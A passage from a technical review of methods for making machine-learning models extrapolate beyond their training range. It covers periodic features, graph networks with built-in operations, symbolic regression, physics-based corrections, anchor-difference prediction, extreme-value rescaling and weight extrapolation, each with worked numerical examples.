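A slightly wrong period does less damage, but the error grows with distance from the training data. If the modeller uses $\sin 0.9x$ and $\cos 0.9x$, the predictions repeat every 6.98 units while the true function repeats every 6.28. The network can correct for this inside the training window, but outside it the predictions fall another 0.7 units behind with each cycle. In a test with several periodic variables, this 10% mistake raised the error outside the window from 0.008 to 0.258, compared with 0.554 for the original inputs. Inside the window, the error fell from 0.008 to 0.004, so testing only on familiar data would have led the modeller to choose the wrong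 period.

Modeling only part of the structure can produce larger errors than ignoring it. With four interacting periodic variables, transforming only some of them gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 when none were transformed.

Folding also works on images. Hospitals stain tissue samples differently, and a tumour classifier trained on images from three hospitals had an AUC of 0.754 on images from another. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one.) After Aguilar and colleagues used a physical model of how dyes absorb light to convert every image to one reference stain, the AUC was 0.984. Standardising the colours of each image instead gave 0.987, so the physical model was not essential in this case.

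Taking logarithms of both variables turns a relation such as $y=x^2$ into a straight line, but it doesn't bring new inputs into the training range. On noisy data from this relation, with training inputs between 1 and 2 and test inputs between 2 and 10, a linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, had an error of 85.4% on the same logarithms because the test inputs were still outside its training range. With the sine and cosine inputs, which do bring new points into that range, its error had fallen from 226% to 0.1%. Any model that interpolates well can therefore use the sine and cosine inputs, but logarithms help only if the model extends the correct straight line beyond its training data.

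### Networks that perform the right operations

A network's architecture can also encode the assumption. Xu and colleagues studied graph networks, which work on sets of nodes joined by edges. Each node repeatedly collects information from its neighbours, processes it with a small ReLU network and combines the results, usually by adding them.

One of their tasks was to find the shortest path between two nodes. The classic Bellman–Ford algorithm does this by repeating the update

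$$d_k(u)=\min_{v}\big[d_{k-1}(v)+w(v,u)\big],$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to node $u$ in at most $k$ steps, $v$ ranges over its neighbours and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the edge between them. If the neighbours are at distances 3 and 5, and the edges from them have lengths 4 and 1, the new distance is the smaller of 7 and 6.

If the graph network takes the minimum over neighbours, its ReLU part only has to learn the addition $d+w$, a linear function that ReLU networks can extrapolate when the training data cover enough directions. If the network sums over neighbours instead, the ReLU part has to learn to imitate the minimum. It can do this within the training range, but its straight-line extrapolation fails on larger distances.

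The experiments supported this reasoning. Networks with the minimum built in did much better on graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths, though building it in mattered less on graphs like those used in training. Xu and colleagues also proved a result for a simpler task, finding the largest number of edges at any node: networks that only add can't extrapolate well, but networks with a built-in maximum can.

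Even with the right operation, extrapolation depends on the training graphs. The proof for the maximum requires them to vary, so it doesn't apply if they are all rings, in which every node has two edges. Errors were higher in experiments with such graphs. For shortest paths, errors were highest when the training graphs had very few or very many edges, probably because a network can solve those graphs with a shortcut that fails on others.

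### Learning the equation

A modeller who doesn't know the right operations can try to find them from data. Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) starts with a list of candidate terms, such as $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and $x_1x_2$. It fits a linear regression on all of them, drops the terms with small coefficients and refits the rest, which leaves a short equation. SINDy is a type of symbolic regression, and many other types also search over how to combine the terms.

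Aguilar and colleagues applied SINDy to the planets described earlier, again with logarithms as inputs. Its error on the more distant planets was 2.1%, a little lower than ordinary linear regression's.

SINDy assumes that its list of candidate terms contains the true ones. When the list contained only powers of $x$, SINDy fitted the sine almost perfectly inside the training window, but its error outside was more than 9,999%. With the same list, the error outside was 0.0% when the data came from the Taylor polynomial. An equation is easier to inspect than a network, so an expert might notice that a ninth-degree polynomial is an odd law for a vibrating string, but the problem can't be detected from the fit alone.

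The arithmetic tests on which symbolic regression did best used data without noise. Noisy measurements make the search for an equation harder, because several short equations may fit them about equally well.

### Physical laws with a learned correction

Sometimes theory supplies most of the equation and a network has to learn only the remainder:

$$\hat y(x)=p(x)+r(x),$$

where $p$ is the physical law and $r$ the learned correction. The climate models with learned corrections have this form, and so do the option-pricing networks built around known asymptotes.

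Learning only a correction to a known law helps outside the data because the correction curves less than the full function. Suppose the true function is $1.1x^2$, the law is $x^2$, and the data stop at $x=3$. A ReLU network without the law continues in a straight line and predicts 29.7 at $x=6$, where the true value is 39.6. With the law, only the correction $0.1x^2$ continues in a straight line, and the total prediction is 38.7. The error falls from 9.9 to 0.9 because the correction curves one eleventh as much as the full function.

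Building a wrong law into a model can make extrapolation worse. If the truth is $3x$, a ReLU network without a built-in law can continue it exactly and predict 18 at $x=6$. If $x^2$ is built in as the law, the network has to learn the correction $3x-x^2$. The learned correction cancels the law's error inside the data but continues as a straight line outside, so the model predicts 27 at $x=6$ instead of 18. Good predictions on familiar inputs don't confirm the law, because the correction can hide its errors there.

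Physics can also enter through the inputs. Xu and colleagues trained graph networks to predict how bodies move under gravity. The networks extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances until the researchers supplied, for each pair of bodies, the quantity

$$\frac{m_v\,(\mathbf x_v-\mathbf x_u)}{\lVert\mathbf x_v-\mathbf x_u\rVert^3}.$$

A body's acceleration is a constant times the sum of these vectors. The vectors contain no new information, since the network already had the masses and positions, but it no longer had to learn that gravity weakens with the square of the distance.

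Aguilar and colleagues similarly write that building differential equations into a network helps when the equations match the real process and makes predictions worse when they don't.

### Predicting from a difference

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, don't need a known law or period. Their method predicts the outcome at a new input $x$ from a training input $x'$, called the anchor, and the difference $\Delta=x-x'$:

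$$\hat y(x)=\mathbf f(\Delta)\cdot\mathbf g(x'),$$

where two networks $\mathbf f$ and $\mathbf g$ each return a short list of numbers, which the method multiplies pairwise and adds up. It trains on pairs of training points. If the training inputs run from 20 to 40, a prediction for 50 can use the anchor 35 and the difference 15. Both are familiar separately, and only their combination is new.

The main assumption is that the outcome is a sum of a few such products. A sine meets it exactly with two:

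$$\sin(x'+\Delta)=\sin x'\cos\Delta+\cos x'\sin\Delta.$$

The method can therefore continue a sine without sine and cosine inputs. In tests on functions of one variable, it extrapolated periodic functions accurately but did much worse on a polynomial. Netanyahu and colleagues explain that repetition creates the simple product structure the method needs. This can't be the whole explanation, since $(x'+\Delta)^2=x'^2+2x'\Delta+\Delta^2$ needs only three products. Their theorem suggests another possible cause. Its error bound becomes very large if one of the products hardly varies in the training data, so a function can satisfy the assumption and still have no useful guarantee.

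The method can also generally extrapolate only by about one width of the training range. If the training inputs run from 20 to 40, the largest anchor is 40 and the largest difference seen in training is 20, so the method can't extrapolate above 60.

The main tests used simulated robots. In one, a robot learned to push an object to goals on one side of a table and then had to push it to goals on the other side. The average final distance from the goal was 0.02 with the new method, compared with 0.26 for both a standard network and a linear model. In an easier task, where the robot only had to reach the goal, the new method and the linear model both had an error of 0.007.

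*Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applies the method to offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from recorded data. The paper treats the method as a special case of predicting new combinations of familiar parts. DExtrI addresses the same kind of problem, but uses combinations already in the original data instead of having the modeller create them by subtraction.

### Rescaling the tails

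Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, use extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare large observations. Under broad conditions, the part of a distribution above a high threshold $u$ approaches a standard shape, the generalized Pareto distribution. Its quantiles are

$$Q(\tau)=u+\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{1-\tau_0}{1-\tau}\right)^{\gamma}-1\right],$$

where $\tau_0$ is the share of observations below the threshold, $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ sets how heavy the tail is. A modeller can estimate both from the largest observations and then calculate values more extreme than any in the data.

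Their method, progression, does this for the input and the outcome separately, then uses the results to convert both variables to a scale on which they have the same distribution. The key assumption is that, on this scale, the median outcome follows a nearly straight line at the edge of the data. The method fits that line, extends it and converts the result back to the original units. Within the range of the data, one version uses a random forest.

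A straight line in the rescaled variables can become different curves in the original ones, depending on the choice of tails. Suppose $y=x^2$ without noise and the threshold is at $x=3$. The largest inputs then produce the largest outcomes, and the rescaled relation is exactly a straight line. If the chance of an input above $x$ is $1/x$, the outcome has $\gamma=2$ and $\sigma=18$, and the method returns $x^2$ at every distance. If that chance is $e^{-x}$, the theoretical limit for the outcome is $\gamma=0$, with $\sigma=6$ at this threshold, and the method returns the linear continuation $9+6(x-3)$.

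Buriticá and Engelke prove that progression's relative error tends to zero as the threshold rises, over a range that extends past the data. Its straight-line assumption holds for many models with noise added last, as well as for the kind that engression uses. In simulations, progression extrapolated better than random forests. With several inputs, however, it assumes that their effects add up, so it can't predict a new interaction.

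The theory also assumes that the variables have no upper limit. An outcome that saturates violates this assumption, as would a river that spills over its banks at a level above any on record. A tail estimated from the largest recorded flows would then be wrong for the flood.

### Extrapolating the weights

All these methods keep the network's weights fixed once training ends. Saynisch-Wagner and Sari (2025), in *Conditional updates of neural network weights for increased out of training performance*, propose to extrapolate the weights themselves:

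1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Train it further with the emphasis on a single training point, record how the weights change, and repeat this for many points.
3. Fit a regression that predicts each weight from properties of the point, such as its depth in the ocean.
4. For a new input, use these regressions to calculate a new set of weights, and predict with those.

This approach assumes that the weights change in a regular way from one part of the training data to another, and that this pattern continues outside that data.

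In one test, a network learned to calculate the density of sea water using data from depths shallower than 2,000 metres. Below that depth, extrapolating the weights reduced the error by 50 to 100%. In another, a network learned the uncertainty of wind speeds at one point in the Southern Ocean and then predicted it on land. The average improvement over repeated runs was about 5%, but individual runs ranged from 2% worse to 14% better.

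A third test used a simulation in which the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents, collapses. Networks trained on the years before the collapse predicted the later years better on average with extrapolated weights, although some did worse. Regressions with higher powers of the predictors gave worse results because the data from before the collapse hardly constrained the extra terms.

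Three anonymous referees commented on *Conditional updates of neural network weights for increased out of training performance* (2026) when it was submitted to a journal. One was puzzled that the method works at all, because very different weights can produce the same output. Another called polynomials a bad choice for the regressions because they extrapolate wildly. The third objected that the method was compared only with an unmodified network. The journal later published a revised version.

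A small example shows why the first objection is serious. For $y=x^2$, fitting the one-weight model $\hat y=wx$ exactly at $x=1$, 2 and 3 gives weights of 1, 2 and 3. Extending the line through these weights to $x=6$ gives $w=6$ and the correct prediction, 36. If the model instead has an intercept and matches the tangent at each point, the slopes are 2, 4 and 6 and the intercepts are −1, −4 and −9. Straight lines fitted to the slopes and to the intercepts then give a prediction of 51.3 at $x=6$. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from how the modeller wrote the model. The third objection matters because Hsieh's experiments show that a standard network is often easy to beat outside its data. A linear regression would have been a more informative comparison.

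### Straight lines in better variables

Most of these methods rely on a linear relation somewhere, although not in the original variables.

| Method | What is linear | What determines the variables |
|---|---|---|
| Engression | the transformed outcome, $g^{-1}(Y)=X+\eta$ | the spread of the outcomes |
| Logarithms | the relation between the logarithms | theory |
| Graph network with a minimum | the addition that the network learns | the algorithm |
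| Equation learning | a weighted sum of terms | the modeller's list and the data |
| Prediction from a difference | for each anchor, a weighted sum of learned features of the difference | pairs of training points |
| Rescaled tails | the main trend at the edge of the data | the largest observations |

A global linear fit does the same thing with the variables as measured. The approach of Muckley and colleagues lies in between, because they used a search to choose engineered features and then fitted an ordinary linear regression to them. Structured models and linear fallbacks are therefore more similar than they look. Sine and cosine inputs are a partial exception, because they remove the need to extrapolate, and a nonlinear model can then do as well as a linear one.

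When a model must still extrapolate after the modeller has found the right variables, a linear model can be a better choice than a network. On the distant planets, linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, compared with 60.9% for a network with the same inputs. Aguilar and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated chemical reaction whose rate depends on products of concentrations. With those products as inputs, linear regression recovered the equation and had an error of 0.0% outside the training range, while a network had an error of 16.9%.

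Hsieh's preference for a line is therefore well supported for those variables, but the choice of variables can matter as much as the choice of a line.
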